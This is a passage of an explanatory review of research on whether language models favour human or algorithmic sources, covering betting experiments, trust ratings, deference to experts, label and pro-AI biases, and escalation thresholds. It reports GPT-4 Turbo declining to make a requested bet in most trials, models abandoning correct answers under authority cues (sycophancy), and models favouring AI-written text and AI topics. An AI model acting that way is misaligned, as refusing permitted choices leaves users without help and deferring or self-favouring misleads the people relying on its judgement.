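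The models had also favoured the algorithm most in these two tasks, so a flaw in the prompt's layout would most likely have shown up here. The control makes it unlikely that layout, order or answer format caused the original result. The cause must be something that changed when the human was removed from the prompt.

Several explanations remain. The original prompts compared a named profession with an unspecified "algorithm", and the profession may have affected the models' choices. Matchmakers and film critics aren't known for accurate forecasts, so a preference for an algorithm over either of them might not extend to a doctor. The models did bet on the algorithm least often in the task where the human was a doctor. A control with two humans, or one that gave the same human different job titles, would have helped to separate these explanations.

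In the opening line of the heart disease prompt, the user has built the algorithm but has only asked the cardiologist for predictions. A model that tends to please its user might also bet on the algorithm because it is the user's own product. The control can't distinguish this from a general preference for algorithms, because with two algorithms in the prompt, the cue would no longer favour one side. A simple test would be to change the line so that someone else built the algorithm.

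### The bet, the answer format and the refusals

The models had nothing to win or lose, unlike Dietvorst and colleagues' participants, so the $100 bet in the prompt served only as an instruction to pick the more accurate source. This probably matters less than it would for people, who may answer carelessly when nothing is at stake.

GPT-4 Turbo often declined to bet, despite the instruction. Under the prompt's rules, this was the worst option, because it lost $100 for certain while a bet on either source had some chance of success. Neutral answers made up 9.9% of all outputs, and GPT-4 Turbo produced 94% of them, so it declined to bet in roughly 890 of its 1,200 trials (74%). The heart disease task drew about 200 neutral answers. The other seven models gave fewer than 60 across all six tasks, so GPT-4 Turbo must have declined at least 140 of its 200 heart disease bets.

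Bo and colleagues excluded these neutral answers from their analysis of correct bets. The answers were spread evenly between the two conditions, so the exclusion probably didn't create or hide a bias towards algorithms. But it means GPT-4 Turbo's good result is based on about 300 bets, and how it would have bet in the other 900 trials is unknown. The exclusion also gives less weight to one of the more accurate larger models, which may lower the average for that group. An assistant that refuses to choose three times out of four also isn't much use to the hospital, even if it chooses well the rest of the time.

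The answer format may also have caused some mistakes. The eight models had no separate reasoning stage, and the prompt allowed only the name of a source, so they couldn't write out a count of the correct predictions before answering. But poor counting would presumably cause mistakes in both directions, and most of the mistakes favoured the algorithm.

An earlier version of the same research gives a more serious reason for caution. In *Does GPT Distrust Algorithms?*, Bo, Mok and colleagues (2024) had GPT-3.5 Turbo play a participant in a much closer copy of the original human experiment. Over a conversation of many messages, it made predictions and saw its own results, a statistical model's, both or neither. It then chose whether to use itself or the statistical model for one more prediction, with a $1 prize for accuracy. In other versions, the alternative to the statistical model was another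 participant, a college student or an expert.

Here, though, in 12 of the 20 combinations of task and human alternative, GPT-3.5 Turbo showed the same aversion to the statistical model as the people in the original experiment. Another four were borderline. In the student task, when the alternative was its own predictions, it chose the statistical model in 82% of the conversations in which it had seen its own results, but in only 39% of those in which it had seen the statistical model's results. (Some conversations included both, so the groups overlap.) Calling the human an expert had an even stronger effect. When the alternative was an expert probation officer, GPT-3.5 Turbo chose the statistical model at most 12% of the time.

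In the later experiment, a model of the same name was significantly better at recognising a strong algorithm than a strong probation officer. The two experiments differed in too many ways to identify the reason. The first used a long conversation, real data, predictions from trained statistical models and the label "statistical model", while the second used a single message, fixed accuracies and the label "algorithm". The first also mainly tested whether seeing the statistical model's predictions made GPT-3.5 Turbo less willing to rely on it, while the second tested whether models picked the source with the better record. Still, the direction of the bias in at least one model depended on how the researchers set up the choice, so the result from the single-message bet may not apply to an assistant that sees a doctor's predictions one at a time over several weeks.

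### The rerun of January 2026

For the rerun, Bo and colleagues used six newer models, again in pairs: GPT-5 and GPT-5 mini, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Haiku 4.5, and Llama 4 Maverick and Llama 4 Scout. They fitted the same regression, and its estimates give the following chances of a correct bet:

| | 2024, human stronger | 2024, algorithm stronger | 2026, human stronger | 2026, algorithm stronger |
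|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smaller models | 31% | 78% | 93.4% | 98.4% |
| Larger models | 68% | 97% | 96.5% | 99.6% |

For the smaller models, the gap between the two conditions fell from 47 percentage points to 5, and for the larger ones it fell from 29 points to 3. The smaller 2026 models were also far better at recognising a strong human than the larger 2024 models. Half of the 2024 models were versions of Llama, compared with a third of the 2026 models, but that difference in the mix can't plausibly account for an improvement this large. In the hospital with the 90% accurate cardiologist, letting a smaller 2026 model choose the source would give about 87% accuracy, compared with 63% for a smaller 2024 model.

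It is harder to establish whether any bias remains. The estimated effect of having the algorithm as the stronger source was still positive, but its p-value of 0.06 narrowly missed the conventional 0.05 threshold. If the label made no difference, an effect at least this large would occur by chance about 6% of the time. Bo and colleagues conclude that a preference for algorithms is probably still detectable. The few mistakes the newer models made also point that way. The smaller models bet on the wrong source in 6.6% of trials when the human was stronger and in 1.6% when the algorithm was, so about four out of five of their mistakes favoured the algorithm. For the larger models, the share was nearly nine out of ten.

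The larger models' remaining bias toward the algorithm might be little more than a tendency to choose it when the two sources' records tie. If the records varied at random, as the printed example suggests, there would have been some ties, and the supposedly weaker source would occasionally have had the better record. A model that always followed the record and chose the algorithm only to break ties would count as correct in about 99.2% of trials with a stronger algorithm and 97.0% with a stronger human, close to the 99.6% and 96.5% estimated for the larger models. This explanation is conjecture based on one example, and it wouldn't fully account for the smaller models' mistakes. Checking the individual records would show whether it is right.

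The rerun kept the wide gap in accuracy, which is probably the biggest limit on what its good results can show. A source that is right half the time on a yes-or-no question may be no better than a coin flip, so it is easy to choose a 90% source over it. Real comparisons between clinicians and prediction rules are often close to ties. A small preference for algorithms could have almost no effect when one source has nine correct predictions and the other has five, but still decide most choices when the scores are eight and seven.

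Choices between sources with similar records would be harder to score, because a moderate prior belief in algorithms could reasonably decide them. A trial with equal records would have no correct answer, so any consistent choice would show how strongly a model leaned towards one source when the evidence favoured neither. The experiment was not designed to include such trials in either 2024 or 2026.

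### Evidence from later models

Nobody appears to have rerun the bet on models released since January 2026. The closest later experiment is in *Tradeoffs between objective outcomes and human enjoyment of work* (Collins, Mieczkowski and colleagues, late November 2026), which tested 21 models, including DeepSeek-V4-Pro and OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol. Each model played a manager assigning projects to either a human worker or an AI. The model received the difference in expected accuracy between the two instead of a track record. This difference ranged from 35 points in the AI's favour to 35 points in the human's. The model also received a rating of how much the human would enjoy the project compared with their usual work.

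The researchers then estimated how many points of enjoyment it took to offset one point of accuracy. For 200 human participants who made the same choices, it took about 3.5, so a project that the person would enjoy 35 points more than usual could make up for a 10-point disadvantage in accuracy. The models varied widely, and their choices depended heavily on how important the project was. At low stakes, 17 of the 21 models gave enjoyment significantly more weight than people did. At high stakes, 19 gave it significantly less, and five models, including GPT-6.1 Sol and DeepSeek-V4-Pro, chose the more accurate worker every time accuracy and enjoyment favored different workers.

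Those five did so even when the accuracy gap was only five points, compared with 40 in the betting experiment. But they didn't have to work out the gap from a list of cases, which is where the 2024 models often went wrong. One of the five was Llama 3.3 70B, a close relative of the Llama 3.1 70B in the original bet. This hints that even models of that generation could act on a difference in accuracy when told about it outright, although the emphasis on high stakes may have helped.

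The experiment is less informative about bias towards humans or AIs. Only the human could enjoy the work, so a model that chose the less accurate worker might have been considering the person's feelings, either by giving them work they would enjoy or by sparing them an unpleasant task. Collins and colleagues include a constant in their regression that would capture a lean towards the human or the AI when the two are equally accurate and the project is as enjoyable as usual. But their main results concern the trade-off between accuracy and enjoyment, and they don't use the constant to compare the models' preferences for humans or AIs.

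## What models say they trust, whom they follow in other tests, and possible causes

The hospital could leave out the track records and ask its assistant whether it trusts cardiologists or algorithms more. In 2024 the assistant would probably have named the cardiologist, then bet on the algorithm once it saw the records. Bo and colleagues tested the same eight models both ways. Other researchers have tested whose answers models follow, whether a label changes how much models trust a text, and how highly they rate AI as a career or an investment. In some of these tests models favour people, and in others they favour AI, so anyone who read about only one test could easily guard against the wrong mistake.

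### Trust ratings without a track record

Bo and colleagues had models rate their trust in humans and algorithms on 27 tasks, 26 of them from Castelo and colleagues' study of people. Each prompt listed the tasks and asked how much the model would trust a relevant professional and an algorithm with each one, from 1 (no trust) to 100. The tasks ranged from estimating air traffic to recommending music, where the professional was a radio DJ. The prompt included nothing about how well either one performed. Each model rated every task 100 times.

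All eight models gave the human a higher average trust rating than the algorithm, with gaps ranging from 5.14 points for Claude 3 Sonnet to 30.68 for Llama 3 70B. Five models rated the human significantly higher in every task, whereas Castelo and colleagues' participants leaned towards the human in 20 of 26 tasks. The format may have encouraged the models to favour the human, because they rated both sources in the same answer, while each participant rated only one.

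The models' gaps also tended to be wider on the tasks where people's gaps were wider. For each model, Bo and colleagues fitted a line that predicts its gap on a task from people's gap on the same task. The slope was positive and statistically significant for all eight models. It was steeper for the larger models, so their aversion to algorithms varied across tasks more like people's did, even though they were less averse on average (a gap of 15.7 points, against 21.2 for the smaller models).

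The gap in trust also depended on what the prompt called the algorithm. It narrowed when the algorithm had a specialised title, such as "autonomous driving algorithm" for driving a car, and widened when the prompt said "LLM agent". All the models rated the human significantly higher in both versions, so the contrast between a qualified professional and an anonymous algorithm explains only part of the result. The models also reported less trust in systems of their own kind than in an unspecified algorithm.

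A positive gap is not as clearly an error as a bet on the weaker source, because a rating given without a track record expresses only a starting belief, and some tasks, such as composing a song, have no correct answer to check it against. For heart disease or student grades, though, the studies comparing professionals with formulas give little reason to start out trusting the human more.

The purpose of a decision can also shift such ratings, at least in an old model. In a Beihang University study, *Do large language model outputs exhibit algorithm aversion?* (Liu, He and colleagues, 2026), GPT-3.5 rated human experts and algorithmic tools for six kinds of decision. Its trust ratings for the algorithms fell when the goal was human-centred and rose when it was machine-centred. People showed a similar pattern and also judged an AI more favourably when its expressed preferences matched their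 own. A developer who trains a model on people's approval might therefore unintentionally teach it to repeat those people's views about algorithms.

### From the ratings to the bets

To compare the ratings with the bets, Bo and colleagues took the six tasks common to both and counted a rating as a choice of the human whenever the human scored higher. They then divided one share by the other:

ratio = P(human rated higher) ÷ P(bet on the human)

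The ratio was above 1 for every model, from 1.29 for Claude 3 Sonnet to 8.52 for Claude 3 Haiku, with a median of 2.62.

A model can have a ratio above 1 without making a bad bet. If it always rated the human higher and then followed every track record correctly, its ratio would be 2, because the human had the better record in only half the trials. The median ratio of 2.62 is too high for that explanation. Because no model can rate the human higher more than 100% of the time, the half of models at or above the median must have bet on the human in at most 38% of trials, so they sometimes bet on the algorithm when the human had the better record. Claude 3 Haiku bet on the human in at most 12% of trials.

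In these six tasks, Claude 3 Sonnet mostly favoured the algorithm in both its ratings and its bets, and Llama 3.1 8B mostly favoured the human in both. The other six models favoured the human in their ratings and the algorithm in their bets.

It's less clear what made the models switch. The two tests required different kinds of answer, and only the bet came with a track record, shown as a table of past cases. Bo and colleagues stayed close to the original human experiments, so no model placed a bet without a track record or gave a rating after seeing one. Testing either combination would help show whether the track record or the form of the question caused the change.

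By January 2026 the pattern had reversed. The average trust gap was close to zero in the six newer models, and only GPT-5's differed significantly from zero, in the algorithm's favour. Yet all six rated the algorithm higher more often than chance would explain. This can happen if the algorithm is often rated slightly higher and sometimes much lower. For example, if it led by 5 points in 18 tasks and trailed by 10 points in the other 9, the average gap would be zero, even though it was rated higher in two-thirds of the tasks. The real ratings may have followed a similar pattern, because the newer models still favoured people in the more subjective tasks.

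The ratio of ratings to bets fell below 1 for all six, though less clearly for Claude Haiku 4.5 and Llama 4 Scout. These models usually bet on the stronger source, so they bet on the human in nearly half the trials, and a ratio below 1 mostly reflects their ratings. For prediction tasks, a slight lean towards algorithms may be reasonable when there is no track record. A hospital that relied on the ratings would still have been misled in both years. In 2024 it would have expected its assistant to favour the cardiologist too much, and in 2026 it might have worried about a lean that rarely changed a bet when one source was clearly better.

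### Experts, friends and other models

An assistant that has already formed an answer may also have to decide what to do with somebody else's. Bajaj and Tiganj (2026), in *Who Do LLMs Trust?*, gave four models yes-or-no questions together with answers attributed to experts, friends or other language models. They used 300 questions each from BoolQ, which tests understanding of a short passage; StrategyQA, which requires several steps of reasoning; and ETHICS, which requires moral judgements. One BoolQ prompt contains a passage about the Central Bank of India, the question of whether the bank is nationalised, and a statement that nine domain experts all answered no.

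The researchers made up these answers, and made them correct for a random half of the questions whatever the label. When all nine answers were wrong, the models agreed with them this often:

| Questions | Nine experts | Nine other models |
|---|---|---|
| BoolQ | 36.5% | 16.0% |
| StrategyQA | 39.0% | 15.5% |
| ETHICS | 63.9% | 38.7% |

Nine friends had about as much influence as nine other models. The tested models got 10% to 12% of the BoolQ questions wrong with no outside answers. Wrong answers from other models added roughly 5 percentage points to that baseline error rate, and wrong answers from experts added roughly 25.

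Bajaj and Tiganj call this harmful conformity. It did make the answers worse, but the models had no way to detect that these experts were right only half the time. Suppose a model gives its own answer a 90% chance of being right and treats experts as right 90% of the time. One expert who disagrees should make the two answers equally likely, and a second, independent expert who agrees with the first should make the model switch. By that standard, models that kept their answers against nine experts in more than 60% of cases seem to have given the experts too little weight, if anything. It is also reasonable to give nine language models less weight than nine experts, because models trained on similar text may make the same mistakes.

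Bajaj and Tiganj also measured how much probability Llama 3.3 70B gave to "yes" and "no" on the BoolQ questions, which shows the size of the effect more clearly. When nine experts gave the wrong answer, the log-odds of that answer rose by 7.97 on average, which multiplies the odds by about 2,900. Nine other models multiplied the odds by about 40, and nine friends by about 10. Even shifts this large may not change the final answer if the model was extremely confident in the right answer to begin with.

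In a second experiment, a human and another language model gave the tested model opposite answers. The tested model usually kept the answer it had given without advice. When the human was an expert, the model changed its answer in 7.1% of BoolQ trials, and 91% of those changes were to the expert's answer. The share of changes that went to the expert's answer was 95% on StrategyQA and 81% on ETHICS. By design, the expert contradicted the model's original answer in half the trials, and the other language model did so in the rest. The BoolQ figures therefore imply that the tested model switched only about 13% of the time when the expert contradicted it, and about 1% of the time when the other language model did.

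When a friend replaced the expert, only 28% to 40% of the changes were toward the human. The other language model had more influence than the friend, so these models can't have been following a general rule of trusting people over machines.

Models also defer to rank on medical questions. Joswin, Medicherla and Mammen (2026), in *A Mechanistic View of Authority Hierarchy in LLM Sycophancy*, gave three small models hints that pointed to wrong answers and attributed the hints to people with different levels of expertise. The models yielded more to hints from people with higher apparent authority, and step-by-step reasoning only partly reversed the effect. *Who Endorsed It?* (2026) found a similar hierarchy, with titles such as "Chief Medical Officer" among those that swayed models most. If the hospital's assistant were one of these models, a senior cardiologist's mistaken remark could lead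 it to abandon a correct diagnosis.

### The same text under different labels

A label can affect how much a model trusts a text even when the model can read the whole text. Sun, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Label Effects*, had eight models rate how much they trusted answers to 150 health questions. Health professionals had written one set of answers and GPT-4o had written another, and each answer appeared under both a human label and an AI label. All eight models gave answers higher ratings under the human label than under the AI label, and most of the differences were statistically significant. But all eight also gave higher ratings to the answers GPT-4o had written, whichever label they carried.

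The 40 people in the study also trusted answers labeled as human (an average of 3.80 on a five-point scale) more than those labeled as AI (3.67), and GPT-4o's answers (3.85) more than the professionals' (3.62). The actual author affected their trust more than the label did.

Sun and colleagues also tried a meaningless placebo tag on several open models. The models' ratings were about as uncertain under the placebo as under the human label, but more uncertain under the AI label. This suggests that the word "AI" lowers confidence more than the word "human" raises it. The models also attended closely to the labels, especially the human one, but they attended most to the placebo, so attention is a poor measure of trust.

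*The human-authorship halo* (2025) found that when models judged literary style, swapping the human and AI labels shifted their choices by 34.3 percentage points in favour of the text labelled human, compared with 13.7 points for people. Describing the AI as "award-winning" made little difference. *Evaluation of Attribution Bias in Generator-Aware Retrieval-Augmented Large Language Models* (2024) found that models answering from a set of documents are more likely to cite those labelled as human-written, even if a language model wrote them.

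Other tests found that source labels had little or no effect on models. In *Source framing triggers systematic evaluation bias in Large Language Models* (2025), attributing a statement to a language model lowered agreement by less than one percent even in the most affected model, and OpenAI's o3-mini agreed slightly more when any source was named. In *Label Over Logic?* (2026), Nahar, Tripto and colleagues had 505 people and three models judge comments that contained logical fallacies. People were more easily misled when the label credited a human, while the models' judgements stayed fairly stable.

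Two of those three models, GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, were also among the eight that rated health answers higher when they had a human label. The difference probably comes from the task. A capable reader can find a fallacy in the text itself, but the text of a health answer may give little indication of whether the answer is true, so it would make sense for models to give the label more weight there.

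### AI-written prose and AI as a subject

The higher ratings for GPT-4o's health answers fit a broader finding that models tend to favour text written by language models, even when its source is unlabelled. In *AI-AI Bias*, Laurito, Davis and colleagues (2024) showed models two advertisements for the same product, one written by a person and one by a language model, and asked which product to choose. In the first version of the study, GPT-4 chose the product with the GPT-4 description 88% of the time, while human research assistants preferred the GPT-4 description 28% of the time.

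The gap was much smaller for scientific abstracts. GPT-4 chose the paper with the GPT-4 abstract 77% of the time, and the assistants preferred that abstract 60% of the time, so GPT-4 may simply have written better abstracts than the scientists did. Laurito and colleagues therefore conclude that the models are biased against humans when choosing products, but they call the result for papers inconclusive. They favor a halo effect as the explanation for the product result, in which model-written prose makes a model rate whatever the prose describes more highly.

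The version published in 2025 added film summaries and had five models judge one another's writing. Żatuchin (2026), in *A Shared Taste for Model-Written Text*, used those results to test whether models favour their own writing specifically. Every model chose the products with GPT-4's descriptions in 77% to 95% of cases, compared with 36% for human judges. But beyond the preference that all the models shared, models favoured their own text by only 1.9 percentage points, which could be chance. The study could reliably detect a preference of about 3.4 points, so a smaller one might exist. Żatuchin also found that the order of the two texts often decided the choice. Since the models saw every pair in both orders, this effect mostly pulled the results towards 50% and could have hidden some of the shared preference.

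Models also often recommend AI itself. In *Pro-AI Bias in Large Language Models*, Trabelsi, Shaki and Kraus (2026) asked 11 models for top-five lists of investments, fields of study, careers and start-up ideas, without mentioning AI. At least one AI option appeared in 75% of the lists, usually in first place. Nearly every list of fields of study or start-up ideas had one, but only 41% of the investment lists did. Nobody can say what the correct percentage would be. Trabelsi and colleagues also acknowledge that their prompts, which asked for the best options "right now" or in similar words, may encourage models to mention AI.

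They also had the models estimate salaries from real American job records. In 495 matched pairs of jobs, replacing the ordinary title with the AI-related one raised the estimate by 10.17%, with the occupation, location, industry and other details unchanged. The AI jobs' recorded salaries were only 2.66% higher, so Trabelsi and colleagues conclude that the models exaggerate a real premium.

The title clearly affects the estimate, but the size of the exaggeration is uncertain. The records give the prevailing wage, a standard rate for a type of job in an area, which can differ from what the employer pays. Trabelsi and colleagues matched the jobs by occupation, state and wage level, so this rate can vary little between them even if employers pay AI specialists much more.

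Their third test avoids the problem by having the models estimate a count, the number of degrees and other credentials a university programme awarded in a year. The estimates for AI programmes were about 28% more inflated than those for similar computing programmes. All 11 models favoured AI in both the salary and the degree estimates.

### How these results can all be true

Differences between the tests explain most of the apparent contradictions. When Bajaj and Tiganj told a model an expert's answer, the "expert" label was the only clue to how reliable the answer was. In the betting experiment, the model could see ten of the cardiologist's predictions and how they had turned out, so it had much less reason to rely on the job title. A model could easily defer to experts in the first test and still undervalue a cardiologist's record in the second.

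The same assistant might therefore make both mistakes about one patient. If shown the track records of a risk score and a cardiologist, it might choose the risk score even though the cardiologist was more accurate. If asked for its own diagnosis, it might reach the right one and then abandon it because the cardiologist disagreed. A safeguard that pushed it towards human judgement in general would make the first mistake less likely but the second more likely.

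Tests also use different words for the human and machine sources. An expert persuades a model far more than a friend does, so results about experts can't be generalized to people as a whole. Models in 2024 reported more trust in "an algorithm" than in "an LLM agent", and in the tests where models favored experts over a machine source, that source was another language model. An assistant that ignores another chatbot's opinion might still give too much weight to a risk score.

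The models that preferred AI-written prose weren't told who had written each text, so their choices show a preference for a style of writing rather than any particular trust in machines. Overestimating an AI engineer's salary doesn't involve relying on an algorithm's forecast either. Both tendencies could matter to a hospital that used a model to choose suppliers or plan training, but they provide very little evidence about whether the model would choose the right predictor for the heart patient.

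The mismatch in 2024 between ratings and bets is harder to explain away, because the models, professions and unspecified algorithm were the same in both cases, yet the models mostly reversed their preference.

### Possible causes of the lean

Bo and colleagues suggest that attitudes in the training text, training to use software tools and changes in reasoning ability may have contributed, but they didn't test any of these. Weak counting from examples is the easiest possible cause to assess, because the bets contain evidence about it. Poor counting can make an existing preference more likely to decide the bet, but it can't make a model favour the algorithm in the first place.

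The regressions from the betting experiment make it possible to separate the two. Let L be a model's lean, meaning its log-odds of betting on the algorithm when the record favours neither source, and let R be the pull of the record. If a good record pulls equally hard in either direction, the log-odds of betting on the algorithm are

L + R when the algorithm is stronger
L − R when the human is stronger

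For the smaller 2024 models, the regression puts these at 1.26 and 0.78. Half their sum gives L = 1.02, and half their difference gives R = 0.24. The same calculation for the other groups gives:

| Models | Lean towards the algorithm (L) | Pull of the record (R) |
|---|---|---|
| Smaller, 2024 | 1.02 | 0.24 |
| Larger, 2024 | 1.31 | 2.05 |
| Smaller, 2026 | 0.73 | 3.38 |
| Larger, 2026 | 1.07 | 4.38 |

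The record's effect on the models' choices grew many times over for the smaller models and doubled for the larger ones, while the lean toward the algorithm barely fell. Most of the improvement therefore seems to have come from better use of the examples, as Bo and colleagues suspect. The lean may have survived. A value of 1 means choosing the algorithm in about 73% of ties, which would go unnoticed as long as one source was clearly better. The 73% figure is an extrapolation, since the experiment didn't set out to include ties, and it is no more certain than the regression behind it.

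Weak counting can explain why the lean led to so many bad bets in 2024, but it doesn't explain the lean itself. Attitudes in the training text are an obvious possible cause. They explain the 2024 ratings well, because the models distrusted algorithms in much the same tasks as people did. Bo and colleagues think that more favourable public views of AI may also have contributed to the change in the ratings by 2026. Trabelsi and colleagues suggest a similar influence on how models treat AI as a subject, since much text associates AI with growth and the future.

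But the same attitudes should have made the 2024 models bet on the human, and they bet on the algorithm. The explanation could still hold if different questions draw on different parts of the training text. A question about trust might draw on public unease about machines, while a table of forecasts might draw on decades of research in which formulas did better than people. But in the earlier experiment that copied Dietvorst and colleagues' design more closely, GPT-3.5 often avoided the statistical model, as people had. If forecasting research were the source of the models' preference for algorithms, the preference should have been most obvious in that experiment.

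Training to use tools could at least explain why models favour the algorithm when they bet. Developers teach models to pass calculations and searches to other software and use the results, and this habit of relying on software could extend to an algorithm in a bet. The differences between models don't support this explanation very well. Meta introduced built-in tool calling with Llama 3.1, yet the two Llama 3 models favoured the algorithm in all six tasks, while the Llama 3.1 models did so much less consistently. Newer models generally have more training with tools, but the estimated lean towards the algorithm didn't grow between 2024 and 2026. Too much else changed between these models for either comparison to be decisive.

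*Does a Tool Result Carry More Authority Than Plain Text?* (2026) tests more directly how a model treats tools, by examining whether Claude Opus 5 adopts false claims more readily when they arrive as tool output. The experiment uses a finished model, so researchers would still have to compare models with and without tool training to learn whether that training produced the lean towards algorithms.

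Deference to expertise would make models more likely to bet on the cardiologist, so it can't explain why they chose the algorithm, though it may have weakened that preference. In the earlier GPT-3.5 experiment, calling the human an expert steered GPT-3.5 away from the statistical model. Deference could also explain some of the gap in the 2024 ratings, where every human was a professional.

More is known about where deference comes from, although the evidence is from other tasks. Bajaj and Tiganj suggest that models learn it when developers train them to be cooperative and follow instructions. *How Does Alignment Tuning Shape Representations of Sycophancy and Related Cue-Induced Biases* (2026) compared models that had this training with their base versions, which were trained only to predict text. In four of the five pairs, the base model changed its answer to follow a misleading cue only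 0.2% to 4% as often as the other version did. The paper notes that this could be partly because base models respond less to instructions of any kind.

Pretraining probably produces some deference, which later training then strengthens. *Tracing mechanisms of sycophantic agreement in language models* (2026) looked for the components that make Llama 3.1 8B agree with an opinion in the prompt. Most of the important ones were already active in the base model, and instruction training more than doubled the effect of one group of them. Neither study had a model choose between an expert and an algorithm.

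### An experiment that could separate them

As explanations for the bets, weak counting has good indirect support, deference has support from other tasks, and the effects of training text and tool training remain untested. Researchers could examine all four by varying the heart disease prompt. They would need records in which the human does better, the algorithm does better, or the two tie. Half the prompts would list the ten cases as before, and the rest would give only the totals, such as nine correct out of ten. The human could be a cardiologist in some prompts and another patient in others.

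If models make bad bets because they count poorly, stating the totals should remove most of those bets, but any lean toward the algorithm should still show when the totals are equal. If deference has been limiting that lean, models should choose the algorithm more often when its rival is another patient. The researchers would also have to change the opening line that presents the algorithm as the user's own work.

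To find where the lean comes from, researchers would need versions of one model saved after pretraining, after instruction training and after tool training. A lean already present after pretraining must come from the pretraining text, and one that appears only at the last stage probably comes from tool training. A base model might not follow the instruction to bet, but researchers could compare the probabilities it assigns to the words "Cardiologist" and "Algorithm", much as Bajaj and Tiganj did with "yes" and "no". The most convincing test would be to train two copies of a model that differ only in whether they practise with tools.

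Few groups outside the large developers could afford to train models for this purpose, though some open models come with saved versions from different stages of training. The trials with equal records need only ordinary access to existing models, and they would show directly whether current models still choose the algorithm in about three out of four ties, as the 2026 regression implies.

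## When a model should hand a case to a person

When the hospital's assistant predicts heart disease itself, instead of choosing between two outside predictors, it has to decide which cases to escalate to the cardiologist. Escalating every case would save the cardiologist no time, but without any escalation nobody would catch the assistant's mistakes.

### The escalation threshold

DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju (2026), in *Act or Escalate?*, set out the simplest version of the problem. Let p be the model's chance of being right about a case, c_w the cost of acting on a wrong prediction, and c_l the cost of the human labour that an escalation uses. Acting on a correct prediction costs nothing. The expected costs are

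acting: (1 − p) × c_w
escalating: c_l

The model should act when acting costs no more than escalating, which rearranges to

p ≥ 1 − c_l ÷ c_w

If a mistake costs four times as much as a consultation with the cardiologist, the threshold for acting without one is 1 − 1/4, or 75%. A model with an 80% chance of being right should act, because acting has an expected cost of 0.2 × 4 = 0.8 consultations, while escalating costs one. At 70%, the expected cost of acting rises to 0.3 × 4 = 1.2 consultations, so the model should escalate.

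The model has to estimate p. If its estimates are always ten percentage points too high, they reach the 75% threshold when the true chance is only 65%, so the model makes the wrong choice only in cases between 65% and 75%. At the bottom of that range, the expected loss from acting is equivalent to 0.35 × 4 = 1.4 consultations, when escalating would have used one. A model that is ten points underconfident needlessly escalates cases between 75% and 85%. At the top of that range, it uses one consultation to avoid an expected loss equivalent to 0.6.

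The same bias does more damage when mistakes cost more. If a mistake costs as much as 50 consultations, the threshold is 98%, and a model that is ten points overconfident will act on cases where it has only an 88% chance of being right. Each of those cases costs six consultations on average, while consulting a person would cost one. Overconfidence wastes, on average, at most the size of the bias multiplied by c_w per case.

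### When the doctor can also be wrong

This rule assumes that the human is always right. That is reasonable in DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju's setting, where the model tries to predict what a person would decide, so the person's own decision is correct by definition. But a cardiologist can misdiagnose a patient. If the cardiologist is right with probability q, escalating costs c_l plus the expected cost of the cardiologist's mistakes. The model should then act when

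(1 − p) × c_w ≤ c_l + (1 − q) × c_w

which simplifies to

p ≥ q − c_l ÷ c_w

If the cardiologist is right 90% of the time and a mistake is still as bad as four consultations, the threshold falls from 75% to 65%. A model that applied the 75% rule but was overconfident by ten points would therefore escalate exactly the right cases by accident. If the cardiologist is right only 70% of the time, the threshold is 45%. The model should then never escalate a yes-or-no diagnosis, because it can reverse any prediction that is less than 50% likely to be right, which keeps its answer above the threshold. If consultations are free, the formula becomes the earlier case-by-case rule of using whichever source is more likely to be right.

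Shaikh (2026), in *Knowing When to Ask for Help*, derives the same threshold for a small language model that can pass its work to a larger one. Pathak and Krishna (2026), in *When Should a Failing Robot Ask?*, add the possibility that the person has no answer. Their simulated robot has failed at a task, such as lifting an object, and must either repair the problem it thinks caused the failure or ask a person first. Asking carries a penalty of 3, and the penalty for a wrong repair is 10 higher than for a correct one. The person names the true cause 80% of the time and a wrong one 5% of the time. The other 15% of the time the person can't tell, and the robot relies on its own diagnosis. If that diagnosis is right with probability p, asking changes the chance of a correct repair from p to 0.80 + 0.15p. Asking lowers the expected penalty if it raises that chance by more than 3/10, so the robot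 should ask whenever p is below about 59%.

### Learning to defer

The cardiologist's accuracy also varies from patient to patient, and the patients who confuse the model may confuse the cardiologist as well. Madras, Pitassi and Zemel (2017), in *Predict Responsibly*, introduced a method called learning to defer to deal with this. In the older approach, rejection learning, a model learns to pass on difficult cases and pays a fixed penalty for each. That amounts to assuming that whoever receives the cases is equally reliable on all of them. Madras and colleagues replace the fixed penalty with the human's own error on the case. Training then minimises the total, over all cases, of

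(1 − s) × model's loss + s × human's loss

where s is 1 if the model defers and 0 if it predicts, and "loss" is a measure of how wrong a prediction was. The two approaches are equivalent if the human's loss is the same in every case.

A model that detects skin cancer might do badly on melanomas without pigment. Under rejection learning, it would pass those cases to a doctor. But if the doctor is even worse at recognising them, the model should keep them, even though its predictions are uncertain.

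The method needs a record of what the human decided in each training case. Such data are hard to get, so Madras and colleagues simulated the human decision-makers in their experiments. Training is also difficult because the combined number of mistakes by the model and the human changes in jumps, while standard training methods need a quantity that changes smoothly. In *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert*, Mozannar and Sontag (2020) found a smooth substitute that is "consistent", meaning that with enough data, minimising it leads to the best possible rule for when to predict and when to defer.

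Most later work treated the expert's reliability as fixed, even though people get tired. *Learning to Defer under Expert Drift* (Mou and Wynn, 2026) proposes a method that also uses the expert's recent results. On three tasks, including medical diagnosis, the method adapted to changes in the expert's reliability better than earlier methods did. A hospital could use something similar to send fewer cases to a cardiologist whose accuracy drops at the end of a long shift.

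All of these methods fit a deferral rule to a large set of past cases. A hospital that uses a general-purpose language model may have no such rule, only a prompt that allows the model to escalate. Which cases the model escalates then depends on its own tendencies.

### The thresholds that models use

DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju measured those tendencies in eight models, two from each of four families. They took their four main tasks from records of real human decisions. The models had to predict whether a hotel guest would keep a booking, whether a lender would approve a loan, whether people would label a Wikipedia comment as toxic, and which of two films a viewer would rate more highly.

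Each trial had two turns. In the first, the model read about a case, made a prediction and explained it in a sentence. The prompt usually included a signal about how predictable the case was, such as that lenders had approved 91% of applicants with a credit score above 700. In the second turn, the model saw its own prediction and chose whether to implement it or escalate to a human. The researchers compared cases with different signals to see how a model's escalation rate changed with its accuracy.

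Every model escalated less when it was more accurate, but the overall rates differed greatly. To compare them, DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju fitted a straight line to each model's results and found the accuracy at which it would escalate half the time, which they call its implicit threshold. The prompts in this part of the experiment didn't mention costs, so no threshold was right or wrong. But each one would be the right threshold for some ratio of c_w to c_l, which the last column works out from the first formula above:

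| Model | Implicit threshold | Cost ratio that would justify it |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | 53% | 2.1 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 56% | 2.3 |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 81% | 5.3 |
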